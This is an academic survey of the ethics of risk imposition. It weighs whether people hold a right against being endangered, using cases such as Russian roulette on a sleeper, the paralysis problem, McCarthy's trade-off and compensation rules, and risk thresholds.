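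In a variation on the light-switch case, the flash occurs but the neighbour is not in its path. Thomson thinks that if the coincidences were already in place when the man reached for the switch, he imposed a high risk on his neighbour and so acted wrongly, though blamelessly. This makes it unclear what she means by a risk. Her verdict takes the state of the wiring as given, but if we also take as given where the neighbour was standing, there was no risk at all. The same problem arises for Russian roulette once the cylinder has stopped turning. Thomson could reply that the player's act includes the spin, but someone else might have spun the cylinder an hour earlier. Without a rule about which facts to take as given, we cannot use her explanation to show that the game was wrong.

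She explains the log case differently. Even the man who passes every morning was unlikely to hurt himself, so she does not think the risk to him can explain why the act was wrong. The crucial fact, for her, is that throwing logs into the highway is illegal. One reason for such laws is that the danger would rise sharply if everyone could dump debris on the road, though they also keep traffic moving and prevent eyesores. If the town had set aside a stretch of highway for debris, Thomson thinks throwing a log there would not be wrong, even if one man chose to walk along it every day.

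This approach suits the cumulative risks that troubled Nozick, which only a public rule can limit. It is less convincing about the landowner. When a town sets aside a stretch of road for debris, it changes the law, but it also lets walkers know what to expect, so they can go another way. A better test would be a busy road in a place with no law about logs. Throwing a log there without looking still seems wrong, and Thomson herself calls the landowner negligent.

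### The stove

The case of the woman whose stove accidentally causes her neighbour's death comes from Thomson's earlier essay *Imposing Risks*. Thomson holds that the woman ought not to have caused the death, but that she was permitted to turn on the stove. Zimmerman argues that these verdicts cannot both be true. He accepts the second and so rejects the first.

The conflict arises because the woman caused the death by turning on the stove, and in those circumstances she could not do one without the other. Thomson's view of how claims extend from results to acts leads to the same difficulty, because if the neighbour had a claim that the woman not cause the death, the neighbour also had a claim that she not turn on the stove. By 1990 Thomson seems to have resolved the conflict in the opposite way to Zimmerman. She holds that the man ought not to have flipped his light switch, and the same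 reasoning would make it wrong for the woman to turn on her stove.

Zimmerman later rejected the Harm Thesis and accepted the Risk Thesis in a 2008 book, which Littlejohn examines in a critical notice titled *Living with Uncertainty*. On Zimmerman's view, people ought to do what is best given their evidence, and a person has a right only where someone else has a matching duty. So nobody has a right against a harm that the person who caused it had no reason to expect.

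His main argument against the objective "ought" is a case in which a doctor can choose among three drugs. Drug B will partly cure the patient, which is worth 40. One of drugs A and C will cure the patient completely, which is worth 50, and the other will kill, which is worth −100. The doctor has no idea which is which. If the two are equally likely to be the cure, the expected value of guessing is

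(½ × 50) + (½ × −100) = −25

A conscientious doctor will give drug B, knowing that it is not the best drug. On the objective view, then, the doctor knowingly does what a doctor ought not to do. Thomson allows probabilities, as distinct from anyone's estimates of them, to affect what people ought to do. That would help if the drugs' effects were a matter of chance, but here the only uncertainty is in the doctor's mind.

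Littlejohn finds the case tempting but not decisive, because an adviser who knew that drug A was the cure would also seem to say something true with "You should give drug A." Littlejohn also defends the Harm Thesis with a case of accidental poisoning. Mustard cooks dinner for a new neighbour, Plum, using mushrooms that all the evidence suggests are safe, but the meal makes her violently ill. Another neighbour, White, is equally ill from food poisoning that Mustard did not cause, and Mustard has enough medicine for only one of them. Mustard seems to have a stronger duty to help Plum, which is hard to explain if Mustard did nothing that Plum had a right against.

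Zimmerman objects that such duties of repair leave out people like White, who is just as deserving as Plum. Littlejohn answers that White would be just as deserving if Mustard had poisoned Plum on purpose, and nobody would then deny that Mustard owed Plum more. This seems right, and it suggests that we can keep part of both verdicts about the stove by saying that the woman acted permissibly given her evidence, but infringed her neighbour's claim and may owe something for it. Thomson cannot say this in 1990, because she ties claims to what people ought objectively to do.

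### The sleeper's complaint

McCarthy tentatively reads Thomson as holding that a theory of rights need not explain the ethics of risk. Her own account of rights makes that harder to accept. At the start of the book, Thomson lists what follows from her right that others not break her nose. Other things being equal, they ought not to break it, she may defend herself if they try, they should pay her medical costs if they succeed, and there should be laws about this. All of these consequences except the medical costs also hold for roulette.

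Thomson could explain the use of force without a claim against risk. A bystander who grabs the gun removes a one-in-six chance that the player will infringe the sleeper's claim against being killed. That chance may be high enough to justify force, while the chance that someone making toast will kill a neighbour is far too low. Thomson did not develop this reply herself. *Self-Defense* (Thomson 1991) argues that you may kill a driver who will otherwise run you down, even if he is blameless because a villain has drugged him, but it leaves open what you may do when the harm is only probable.

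Her view also leaves little about compensation unexplained, since even McCarthy concedes that people rarely, if ever, owe compensation merely for imposing a risk that harmed nobody.

Consent is a greater difficulty for Thomson. It may be permissible to expose a volunteer to radiation in an experiment, but not someone who has refused. Thomson can count consent among the circumstances that make a high risk permissible, but she then has to explain why only the consent of the person at risk counts. A claim against the exposure would easily explain this, because nobody else can waive that person's claim. She might say instead that the volunteer waives a claim against the harm that could follow. But volunteers can agree to the exposure and still insist on compensation if they fall ill, so they need not give up their claim against the harm.

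The sleeper's complaint is the hardest thing for Thomson's view to explain. Smith thinks the sleeper would see the game as a violation of his rights, not merely as something the player ought not to have done. Thomson can say that the game was wrong because of what it might have done to him, but not that the player owed it to him not to play. So when he finds out about the game, he can criticise it only as anyone else could. To give him a complaint of his own, her critics have to explain what he lost, since he slept through the game unhurt.

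## What would a right against endangerment protect?

Several defenders of a right against risk start from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's interest theory of rights, which holds that people have a right when one of their interests is important enough to put others under a duty. For example, the interest in staying alive supports a right not to be killed. But someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping person and hits an empty chamber has not damaged that interest. A defender of the right must either find another interest that the game did damage, or show that a right can protect an interest against gambles that turn out not to damage it.

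### Is being at risk bad in itself?

One answer is that the risk was itself a harm, although Thomson denied that merely being at a disadvantage is a harm. The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein distinguishes outcome-harms, such as injuries, from risk-harms, which people suffer just by being exposed to a chance of injury. On her view, the roulette player frustrates the sleeper's preference not to be at risk. But people normally want to avoid risks because they want to avoid injuries, and the sleeper was not injured. The view also seems to count some harms twice. Suppose one person faces a one-in-two chance of an electric shock, another faces a one-in-four chance of the same shock, and both receive it. If risk is a harm, the first person has suffered more than the second, which is hard to believe. In *Undesirably risky affairs*, Zhou nevertheless argues that unwanted risks can harm the people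 exposed to them.

Stephen Perry raises a more basic doubt with his example of the toxin that makes 25% of exposed men ill. If the risk to any particular man only reflects our ignorance of whether he is susceptible, it cannot damage a separate interest in not being at risk. Steigleder notes that Perry later qualified this, because a toxin may also cause hidden changes in everyone who breathes it, making them all more prone to illness. Stefánsson's *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm* discusses a similar case, in which a woman never learns that she has a heart condition that could kill her under enough stress but never does. Even if she is worse off for having a weak heart, the game of roulette changed nothing in the sleeper's body.

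Other philosophers look for a harm that is not physical. Placani argues in *When the Risk of Harm Harms* that intentionally imposing a risk on people without their consent can both wrong and harm them, because it sets back their interest in dignity. But the game seems disrespectful because the player owed it to the sleeper not to play, so the disrespect cannot easily explain that duty. Maheshwari (2021) concludes in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* that risks harm people only through effects they happen to have, such as distress, and the sleeper felt no distress.

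Defenders of the right do not have to settle whether risk is a harm. In *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm*, Thomas Rowe describes a drunk driver who narrowly misses a pedestrian without the pedestrian noticing. Several plausible theories imply that the driver wronged the pedestrian, but Rowe treats whether the risk harmed him as a separate question. Rowe later addresses the wrong itself in *What Is Wrong with Imposing Risk of Harm?* (2025). Whether a risk counts as damage in court is a further question.

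Perry also thinks that risks can infringe rights without being harms. He argues that because people have strong interests in their lives and health, they also have a second-order interest in others not endangering those things, and that this interest supports a separate right. Steigleder and the legal philosopher John Oberdiek object that Perry needs to show that the second-order interest is strong enough to impose a duty on others. And if three-quarters of the men could never have fallen ill from the toxin, it is unclear on Perry's view how the exposure threatened them.

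### Safe options

Oberdiek bases the right on autonomy instead. Following Raz, he holds that people lead autonomous lives only if they have enough acceptable options. Someone who lays traps across a field takes away the option of walking there safely, even if nobody steps on the traps or finds out about them. Oberdiek thinks imposing a risk narrows people's options in the same way.

In another of Oberdiek's examples, every red car of a certain model explodes in use, while the blue ones are safe. The chance of an explosion depends on whether we consider all cars of that model or only the red ones. He thinks this does not matter, because on either description a buyer has fewer acceptable options than if all the cars were safe.

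It is hard to say which option the roulette player took from the sleeper, who was not choosing anything at the time. The best candidate is sleeping safely in his own bed. But staying in bed was not going to hurt him, because there was no bullet under the hammer, whereas the red car would have exploded. The game also put all the sleeper's later choices at risk, but he lost none of them.

Steigleder makes a similar objection using the toxin example. Men who are not susceptible can breathe the air without injury, so the exposure takes no safe option away from them. Oberdiek could say that an option is unsafe whenever the evidence suggests it might lead to harm. Steigleder replies that losing a safe option would then matter only because people have an interest in not being harmed, and Oberdiek was looking for an interest independent of that one.

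Steigleder also doubts that a loss of options is enough to support a right. Workers who dig holes in a pavement may force pedestrians to cross the road, but the pedestrians have little to complain about if the workers fence off the holes and leave a safe way round. Traps also restrict people's movements, but the main objection to them is that they are hidden and dangerous.

### Power over other people's safety

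In December 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets, and slashed the tyres. One car had nearly hit a man's ten-year-old son, and the man's wife complained that nobody had asked them whether they wanted to take part. In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) interpret complaints like this as objections to domination.

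The idea comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) traces it to Roman thought, in which slaves were unfree however much latitude their masters gave them. Maheshwari and Nyholm adopt a definition on which power over someone is dominating if its holder can use it at will and with impunity. They argue that imposing a risk is wrong when it makes people's safety depend on such power. They point out that companies moved their tests from California to Arizona to avoid stricter rules, and that residents there had no say. A swimming coach also exposes pupils to some danger, but does not dominate a pupil who can easily find another coach.

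The account seems to fit roulette, since the player alone decides whether the sleeper will face death, and it makes no difference that the gun does not fire. But in a country with a working police force, the player does not act with impunity, even if he isn't caught. Some republicans hold that power is domination only when social structures support it, as they do a master's, so an opportunist with a gun may not dominate anyone. Maheshwari and Nyholm allow that a single episode can amount to domination, or at least have similar effects.

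A more serious difficulty is that people can dominate others without doing anything to them. If the housemate has a revolver and no fear of the law, the sleeper is at his mercy every night, even when the housemate stays in his own room. The housemate exercises this power when he pulls the trigger, but also when he creeps in to swap the sleeper's pillow, which wrongs the sleeper much less. The one-in-six chance of death seems to be what makes the game so much worse, and the domination account does not explain why that chance matters.

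Maheshwari and Nyholm offer their account as an addition to others, and do not claim that every wrongful risk involves domination. Their account also depends on the ideal of non-domination, which is disputed. In 2023 Niko Kolodny challenged the role that republicans give this ideal in deciding what a state owes its citizens, and Pettit is replying to him.

### What every agent needs

Following Kant and Gewirth, Steigleder holds that all people must regard themselves as entitled to the conditions they need to act and lead a life of their own, and must recognise the same entitlement in everyone else. These conditions include life, health and freedom, so people have rights to them, and others have a duty not to infringe those rights. Endangering someone's life makes a breach of this duty more likely. Steigleder concludes that anyone with a right not to be harmed also has a right not to be put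 at risk of harm without sufficient reason.

Steigleder applies this right even to dangers that turn out to be unreal. Suppose two people find a pistol on a table, and neither knows whether it is loaded. One points it at the other on a whim and pulls the trigger, and nothing happens because the magazine is empty. Nobody was in danger, but beforehand any reasonable person would have thought the pistol might be loaded. He thinks this is enough to infringe the right, because people have to act on what they can know at the time. So he can accept Perry's view that risks reflect our ignorance and still hold that the roulette player infringed the sleeper's right.

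The weakest step in this argument is from harm to risk. The game could have infringed the sleeper's right to life, but it does not follow that it infringed any right of his, and Thomson would have said that it did not. A defender of Steigleder could reply that an entitlement to the conditions for leading a life would be worth little if others could gamble with those conditions whenever they liked. This is a good reply, but it suggests that we do not need a separate interest in safety, because the reasons for a right to life are also reasons for a right against such gambles.

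### The right not to be killed

Maheshwari (2024), in *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, defends the simpler explanation that playing roulette on people is wrong because killing them is wrong. Most people would probably say something like this if asked what was wrong with the game. This explanation also accounts for why, other things being equal, it is worse to risk doing something worse.

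Tom Parr and Adam Slavny had already proposed a version of this view. They hold that risking an act is wrong because it raises the probability of the facts that would make the act wrong. Maheshwari objects that risking an act does not raise the probability of every such fact. If a bad intention is part of what makes a killing wrong, someone who takes the risk with that intention already has it, so taking the risk does not make it more probable. Maheshwari also suspects that Parr and Slavny have described what it is to risk killing someone without explaining why doing so is wrong.

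Maheshwari appeals instead to the general fact that killing is wrong, which is true whether or not anybody dies in a particular game. This fact can explain why playing is wrong even if, as Thomson argued, the game harms nobody when the gun does not go off.

Thomson could accept much of this explanation, because she agreed that the player acted wrongly. The explanation does not show that he wronged the sleeper, and even if he did, he might not have violated a right. Jotwell's *Are Wrongs Always Right Violations?* reviews a 2025 book in which Nico Cornell argues that people can be wronged without anyone violating their rights. Cornell says one sign of a right is that its holder can waive the other person's duty. The roulette case passes this test, since only the sleeper's consent would have counted.

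We can get closer to a right against endangerment by starting from the sleeper's claim not to be killed. Respecting that claim plausibly involves taking it seriously when deciding what to do, as well as not killing him. The player disregarded the claim when he accepted a one-in-six chance of killing the sleeper for fun. Disregard here has to mean imposing the risk without a good enough reason, rather than feeling contempt. Otherwise a drunk driver who worried about pedestrians all the way home would not wrong the ones he endangered. McCarthy also bases the right against risk on people's interest in not being harmed.

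### Who would hold the right, and how strong would it be?

Suppose the player points the gun at a sleeping baby. Babies do not yet choose between ways of life, so on Oberdiek's account it is hard to see what the baby loses. Oberdiek could appeal to the autonomy the child will have later, but the child does not lose that if the chamber is empty. Steigleder may also need to extend his argument, since it starts from what people must assume when they act. If the right against endangerment comes from the claim not to be killed, babies have the right because they have that claim.

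Maheshwari imagines another version of the game in which the player thinks the gun is real, but it is fake. A fake gun closes no options and gives nobody the power to kill. But the player has reason to think he might kill someone, so Steigleder and Maheshwari can still explain why the game is wrong.

How strong the right is also depends on what grounds it. A trap that kills and a trap that breaks a leg can both take away the option of using a path safely. If only the lost option mattered, people would have equally strong rights against both traps. Oberdiek could say that the deadly trap makes the path less acceptable, but it would do so only because death is a greater harm.

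The degree of domination depends partly on how well safeguards protect people from those with power over them. So if two factories each expose their neighbours to a one-in-100,000 chance of death, but only one is regulated, the unregulated factory's neighbours have the stronger complaint. That seems right, but the regulated factory's neighbours are just as likely to die. Maheshwari and Nyholm add that dominating risks are likely to be impermissible whatever their benefits, which would make this right very hard to outweigh.

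Steigleder limits the right against endangerment because agents need freedom as well as safety. He gives them a right to impose some risks, which he calls F-risks. In some F-risks, the possible harm is minor and passing, or the agent can make up for it. For example, someone may drink coffee while reading a borrowed book if she can afford to replace it, but not if it is a first edition with a personal dedication from the author. Other F-risks, such as those of driving, involve serious harm that the agent can prevent by taking care. He calls all other risks W-risks and holds that nobody may impose them without a special justification, such as consent.

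Basing the right on the claim not to be killed easily explains why people have a stronger right against a risk of death than against an equal risk of a broken leg. But it sets no lower limit on the risks that people have a right against. A person whose neighbour is making toast has as strong an interest in staying alive as the sleeper does. If that interest supports a right against a one-in-six chance of death, it might also support a right, however weak, against a chance of one in billions.

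## Would a right against risk forbid almost everything, or can it be outweighed?

If B has a right even against A's toast, the paralysis problem returns. It is easier to assess as an argument with numbered steps:

1. People have a claim that others not expose them to any risk of harm, however small.
2. Almost every ordinary activity exposes other people to some risk of harm, usually without their consent.
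3. So almost every ordinary activity infringes somebody's claim.
4. It is never permissible to infringe a claim.
5. So almost every ordinary activity is impermissible.

Hardly anyone accepts the conclusion, and the second premise is hard to deny, so many philosophers have rejected the first premise, the Risk Thesis. But the argument also needs the fourth, which is about how strong claims are. Without it, the argument reaches only step 3, which is surprising but forbids nothing. *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights*, a research project plan from Stockholm University, attributes two assumptions about strength to Nozick: that rights are absolute, and that a right against a risk is as strong as a right against the harm itself. A defender of the Risk Thesis can reject both.

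### Weighing the claim against the good

McCarthy rejects both. He starts from the absent owner's drug, which a person may take to stay alive. Taking it would be wrong if it gave the taker only a little pleasure, such as a glass of wine would, or if the owner needed it to survive. So whether someone may infringe a claim seems to depend on both the good that would result and the burden to the claim's holder.

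McCarthy takes a rule from Thomson that combines the two, and calls it the Trade-off Idea. Roughly, it is permissible to infringe a claim if the resulting good sufficiently outweighs the burden to the claim's holder. He does not say exactly how much good is enough, but it has to exceed the burden, probably by a lot.

To apply the rule to risks, we need to know how great a burden a risk is. McCarthy measures it by expected harm, so that these three burdens are equal:

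0.1 × 10 units = 0.01 × 100 units = 1 × 1 unit

In other words, a one-in-ten chance of a ten-unit harm is as great a burden as the certainty of a one-unit harm.

McCarthy imagines a man who drives in the country every Sunday for pleasure and so imposes a one-in-a-million risk of death on Jones, who lives near the road. If a death counts as 100,000 bruises, the burden on Jones is a tenth of a bruise, which the pleasure of the drive is enough to justify. If speeding raises the risk to one in 10,000, the burden is ten bruises. Arriving a few minutes early doesn't justify that, but getting a critically injured passenger to hospital does. Exposing Jones to enough radiation to give him a one-in-ten chance of dying is a burden of 10,000 bruises. McCarthy holds that, self-defence and similar cases aside, no amount of good would normally justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation. This does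 not follow from weighing burdens against goods alone, since a large enough good would outweigh any finite burden. He has to add that some burdens are too great for any good to outweigh, which he allows but does not explain.

This weighing differs from the consequentialist's sum partly because the good has to outweigh the burden by a wide margin. McCarthy also allows for Thomson's condition that at least one person must gain more than the holder of the claim loses. This condition would forbid the broadcast game of Russian roulette that the consequentialist had to approve, since no single viewer's enjoyment outweighs a one-in-six chance of death.

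The Stockholm project starts from McCarthy's account but objects to his measure. If rights protect people's interests, it seems odd to ignore how people feel about risk. A cautious person may much prefer a certain one-unit harm to a one-in-a-hundred chance of a 100-unit harm, although McCarthy counts the two as equal. The project therefore proposes that the strength of a right should depend on its holder's attitude to risk. This would give more weight to the people who mind risk most, but it could also bring back some of the paralysis. If one of A's neighbours is terrified of fire, his right might become strong enough to forbid A from making toast. To avoid this, we would have to discount unreasonable fears, and then the strength of the right would no longer depend only on its holder's attitudes.

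Specificationists can avoid the paralysis problem and still keep rights absolute by holding that people have a claim only against risks that nobody has sufficient reason to impose. Steigleder's right against endangerment has this form. McCarthy objects that a right not to be treated impermissibly explains nothing, because we must already know what is permissible to know what the right covers. A specificationist can do better by listing the exceptions, as Steigleder tries to do with his F-risks. The list must then determine when imposing a risk is permissible, which McCarthy uses the Trade-off Idea to do.

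### Asking for consent and using force

McCarthy defends the Risk Thesis by arguing that it is harmless and that it explains facts about consent and prevention that a theory without it would leave unexplained.

The radiation case shows how a right against risk explains the need for consent. If people have a claim against the exposure, it is normally permissible only if they agree to it or enough good comes of it. An ordinary experiment does not do enough good, so the researchers need the subject's agreement.

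McCarthy thinks that people ought to ask for consent even when the good of infringing a claim outweighs the burden, unless asking would be unduly onerous. For example, someone who needs another person's drug does not have to track down the owner, who is away on holiday, before taking it. With everyday risks, it is often hard to know who might be harmed, and there may be thousands of such people. Someone could ask everyone in the building for consent before using a toaster each morning, but the trouble of asking would far exceed the danger.

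McCarthy gives a similar explanation of when people may use force. He suggests that force is permissible only against acts that both infringe a claim and are impermissible, and then only in proportion to the danger. A woman may not use force to stop her neighbour from turning on his gas stove, because this is permissible even though the risk to her infringes her claim. She also may not use force to stop him from being rude, because his rudeness, though impermissible, infringes no claim. Russian roulette meets both conditions, so a bystander may grab the gun. This account supports the Risk Thesis less than the point about consent does, because Thomson can also justify grabbing the gun without appealing to a claim against risk.

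### A right that yields to toast

The most common complaint about McCarthy's view is that it makes rights too easy to override. If the very small pleasure of making toast can override the claims of everyone next door, then other people's rights count for very little, which Smith finds jarring.

McCarthy suspects that this reaction is left over from the idea that rights are absolute, which makes a trivial infringement seem like a contradiction. He adds that people probably don't take very small risks to very large numbers of people seriously enough, so thinking of them as infringements might do some good. If calling these risks infringements did make people respect rights less, philosophers could still accept the Risk Thesis as part of the best theory of rights and leave it out of public debate.

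Smith replies that the complaint does not depend on absolutism. We could replace the fourth premise of the paralysis argument with a weaker one:

4a. It is never permissible to infringe a claim merely for the sake of pleasure.

Someone who believes this can agree with McCarthy about the drug, because saving a life is not merely a pleasure. But many everyday activities, such as making toast, bring only a small pleasure, so this belief implies that they are impermissible. To avoid that conclusion, McCarthy has to show that claims can give way even to a pleasure that small.

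Other rights might help him. Suppose a man steps on the edge of his neighbour's lawn to avoid a puddle. Plausibly, he infringes a claim of hers, since she owns the lawn, but does nothing wrong. If so, 4a is too strict, because keeping one's shoes dry is hardly a weightier reason than wanting toast.

Theft raises a problem for McCarthy, as it did for Nozick's cutoff. Suppose A may make toast for a small pleasure, even though the risk of fire gives B a one-in-a-billion chance of death, and suppose that chance is as great a burden as losing a penny. The Trade-off Idea then seems to imply that A may also steal a penny from B for the same pleasure. Most people who believe in rights would deny this. McCarthy can reply that A ought to ask B for the penny first, which is easy, whereas nobody can ask everyone a fire might reach. But then the difference between making toast and stealing depends on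 how easy it is to ask, so A may apparently take the penny if B is away for the month and A cannot reach him.

The rule has a similar problem with Russian roulette. If the Sunday driver would enjoy playing with a million-chamber gun as much as he enjoys the drive, the rule seems to allow him to play instead. McCarthy can forbid this only by adding that the player's intentions matter.

### What would every driver owe?

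McCarthy argues that rights are not absolute by pointing out that the person who takes the drug owes the owner compensation. But if everyone who infringes a claim owes compensation, and imposing any risk infringes a claim, then drivers owe compensation to everyone they pass. Thomson took this to be a good reason to reject the Risk Thesis.

McCarthy replies that there are two ways to compensate someone for a risk. Under the Direct Payment Rule, whoever imposes a risk immediately pays everyone exposed to it, which Nozick thought would be enormously expensive. Under the Natural Lottery Rule, they instead guarantee you full compensation if the risk leads to harm, and pay nothing if it does not. McCarthy argues that this guarantee is itself full compensation for the risk, because you lose nothing if the harm does not happen and recover the whole loss if it does. On this view, drivers who would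 pay for any injuries they caused have already compensated everyone they pass for the risk.

The guarantee also requires less information. People need to know only who harmed whom, while direct payment requires them to know who endangered whom and how likely the harm was.

A case in Endörfer's *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (2025) suggests another reason to prefer the guarantee. Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path, loses an arm when debris falls from an aeroplane. Ten million people who get no benefit from flying face the same one-in-a-million risk over their lifetimes. If losing an arm were equivalent to losing $1 million, direct payment would give each of them a dollar. About ten of them would lose an arm or suffer something comparable, and that dollar would be their only compensation. Endörfer uses the case against a different moral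 theory, but it applies equally well here. A payment that was fair to Jeb beforehand does not seem to settle what others owe him once he is hurt.

The Risk Thesis might also seem to make a driver who injures someone pay twice, once for the risk and once for the harm. McCarthy avoids this by rejecting the Harm Thesis, at least as a separate right. He points out that knowingly harming someone is imposing a risk with a probability of 1, so the Risk Thesis already covers it. Rejecting the Harm Thesis is more than the problem requires, since one payment can discharge two duties. In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, Handfield and Pisciotta suggest something similar for two careless people who each owe the same victim full compensation. Once one of them has paid, the other arguably owes the victim nothing more.

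The more serious objection is that the guarantee may bring the paralysis problem back. A promise to pay for any harm has its full value only if the person who makes it will be able to pay. Many drivers could not pay for a serious injury out of their own pockets, so they do not fully compensate the people they endanger. And nobody can compensate a person who has died, though driving a car or using a toaster could kill someone nearby.

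Handfield and Pisciotta discuss a case from McCarthy in which a guarantee of compensation would be almost useless. Scientists accidentally expose a hospital visitor to radiation that slightly raises her chance of an incurable cancer. If they wait to see whether she falls ill, and she does, no sum will make up for the loss of most of her life. Handfield and Pisciotta suggest paying her now whatever she would have accepted beforehand to run the risk.

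This is a sensible way to treat Jones, but it is the Direct Payment Rule again, which is unworkable for everyday risks of death. McCarthy puts the risk of killing someone by driving past them at one in ten million. If we value a death at $10 million, a driver who passes 500 people owes each of them a dollar. His figure is probably too high for ordinary driving, but even at a hundredth of it, the driver owes a cent to each of 500 strangers, and finding them would cost far more than the payments.

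A defender of McCarthy could deny that this amounts to paralysis, because an act can be permissible even if the agent will never be able to pay for it. A penniless person may still take the drug to stay alive. But this reply works best when the benefit is large. A penniless person may not drink the absent owner's wine, and going for a Sunday drive is more like drinking the wine than taking the drug to survive.

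Sharing the cost is more promising. Handfield and Pisciotta propose a rule under which people pay according to the risks they impose, and the money goes to those who suffer harm. They imagine ten drivers who each impose a 5 per cent risk of injury on each of the other nine, where an injury costs $200. Each driver owes $10 for each of the other nine, or $90 in all. Over many rounds the scheme should balance, because the drivers owe $900 a round in total and can expect 4.5 injuries, which also cost $900. This resembles compulsory insurance, and it would let people of modest means drive while still compensating those who are injured. But it can't compensate people who are killed. To justify imposing risks of death, we might have to appeal to what everyone gains from living under the same rules, as Hansson does.

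Spafford (2025), in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, would remove the difficulty by denying that people who infringe claims always owe compensation. In one case, a computer glitch sends an email from a woman's account that asks a man to do something and gives him permission to do it. He reasonably believes the email and does what it asks, causing her a great loss. He infringed her claim because she never agreed, but Spafford thinks it would be unfair to make him alone bear the loss.

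If infringing a claim does not always create a debt, A can make toast and owe nothing. But the debt to the owner of the drug was McCarthy's main evidence that the owner still had a claim, and without it a specificationist can say that the owner had none. McCarthy could limit the exception to people who, like the recipient of the email, could not have known that they were infringing a claim. But that would not cover drivers, who know that driving is dangerous.

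Endörfer also wrote about the paralysis problem in a 2025 article, *Human Rights Against Climate Risks and the Problem of Paralysis*. Climate change is an especially hard case for McCarthy's two rules. A single car journey adds very slightly to the risks that billions of people face from floods and heat, including people not yet born. The Natural Lottery Rule applies only if we can tell who harmed whom, and nobody can trace a flood death to one car's exhaust. Paying those at risk directly would mean finding everyone on earth. A public fund that paid all the victims could replace the driver's guarantee, but no driver can set one up alone.

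## Can a threshold separate risks that infringe rights from risks that do not?

McCarthy lets a desire for toast outweigh the neighbours' claims. A simpler view is that the neighbours have no claim, because the risk to them is so small. According to the High-Risk Thesis, people have claims only against risks of harm above some threshold. If the threshold for death were one in 500,000, Russian roulette with an ordinary revolver would be far above it and making toast far below. Making toast would then infringe no claim, so a believer in rights could still hold that nobody may infringe a claim merely for pleasure.

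A threshold for death alone also avoids two earlier problems. It doesn't have to cover stolen pennies, as Nozick's cutoff in expected harm did, and it doesn't require assigning a single size to a risk of several harms, which Thomson thought couldn't be done. A complete theory would need further thresholds for other injuries.

McCarthy objects that it is far from obvious where to draw the line, although he admits that his own theory also leaves a lot to intuition. He also doubts that we need a line, since on his view tiny risks already need almost no justification. But the line matters to anyone who thinks that a small pleasure should not be enough to override a right, and a somewhat arbitrary line might be worth accepting to preserve that view. A more serious worry, which two cases suggest is justified, is that every possible line puts some acts on the wrong side.

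### One bullet among many revolvers

Suppose that A hides one bullet in a pile of otherwise empty six-chamber revolvers. He picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, points the gun at B's head while B is asleep, and pulls the trigger. If there are n revolvers, the chance that B dies is

1/n × 1/6 = 1/(6n)

With 100,000 revolvers the risk is one in 600,000, which is below the threshold. With 200,000 it is one in 1.2 million, less than the one-in-a-million risk that the Sunday driver imposes on Jones. With a billion it is one in six billion, which may be lower than the risk from A's toast.

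Smith calls this low-risk Russian roulette and thinks it has every mark of a rights infringement that the ordinary game has. If he is right, moving the threshold will not help, because any threshold low enough to forbid the game would also forbid the drive.

Smith is inclined to think that even extreme force could be justified. This is hard to accept when there are a billion revolvers, because a bystander who shot A dead would be killing someone to spare B a danger no greater than the one B faces from a toaster next door. But the argument doesn't depend on extreme force. Most people would still let a bystander knock the gun out of A's hand, but nobody may do the same to A's toaster.

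Nozick's explanation was that a game like Russian roulette, unlike driving or running trains, has no value for society and is not a normal or important part of people's lives. Smith finds this unpromising. Making toast has little value for society, and if toasters were rare it would not be a normal part of life either, but it still would not be like roulette. In Shirley Jackson's story *The Lottery*, villagers draw lots every year to choose someone to stone to death, and the custom's importance to them does not make it any better.

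### Does it matter what the player intends?

McCarthy appeals to intention to explain why the Sunday driver may not play Russian roulette with a million-chamber gun instead of driving. Imposing a risk of death is part of the player's reason for acting, while the driver merely foresees the risk. On one familiar view, a bad outcome is harder to justify when the agent intends it.

He also uses the point against the High-Risk Thesis. The usual examples of wrongly intended outcomes are infringements of rights, so perhaps intention matters only where there is a right to infringe. If so, and if a one-in-a-million risk infringes no right, a defender of the threshold cannot use intention to explain why the game is wrong. But a defender could reject this conjecture about when intention matters.

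Smith replies with a case in which the intention seems to be missing. A's toaster has broken, and someone offers to make him a slice of toast if he plays low-risk roulette on B. A wants only the toast and has no wish to endanger B. Yet playing the game for toast seems hardly better than playing it for the thrill.

One could answer that A does intend the risk, as a means of getting the toast. Smith doubts this, arguing that if A intends the risk here, he must also intend it when he uses a toaster, since both times he knowingly chooses a slightly dangerous means. But the toaster's danger does not help A get the toast, since a toaster that could never catch fire would brown the bread just as well. The revolvers' danger might help, because the person offering the toast wants A to play roulette and might not be satisfied with a pile of revolvers that had no bullet in it.

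We can repair the example by making the risk useless to everyone. Suppose the other person only wants to hear a click and doesn't care whether there is a bullet in the pile, and A aims at B's head only because he happens to be facing B's bed. Pulling the trigger still seems outrageous.

In another of Smith's cases, A doesn't want toast and switches on his toaster solely to impose a tiny risk of death on B. This is nasty, and McCarthy might call it impermissible. But if B found out and broke A's fingers to stop him, we would side with A. So intention may make some difference, but not enough to explain why we judge the toaster and the gun so differently.

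### Poison in the pond or the river

A threshold also causes trouble when a risk falls on many people. McCarthy adapts a case from the philosopher Dennis McKerlie, in which a man wants to get rid of a poisonous chemical without paying for safe disposal. He can dump it in a pond, which exposes one neighbour to a one-in-100,000 risk of death, or pour it into a river, which exposes each of a million people to a one-in-a-million risk. Smith raises the neighbour's risk of harm to one in a thousand and leaves the others at one in a million.

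If the million risks are independent, the chance that everyone downstream escapes is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

There is about a 63 per cent chance that the river harms at least one person. The expected number of victims is one, compared with a thousandth of a victim for the pond. The 63 per cent figure depends on the individual risks being independent, but the expected number of victims does not. If the chemical would harm either everyone or no one, the chance of any harm would be only one in a million, but the expected number of victims would still be one.

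If the threshold is one in 500,000, using the pond infringes the neighbour's claim, but using the river infringes no one's. Other things being equal, the man should therefore use the river, even though this is far more likely to hurt someone. McCarthy thinks that if using the pond is impermissible, using the river must be too, and that the natural explanation is that the claims of a million people add up. The High-Risk Thesis rules out this explanation because it implies that those people have no claims. McCarthy doesn't treat the case as decisive, because philosophers have no settled theory of how rights combine.

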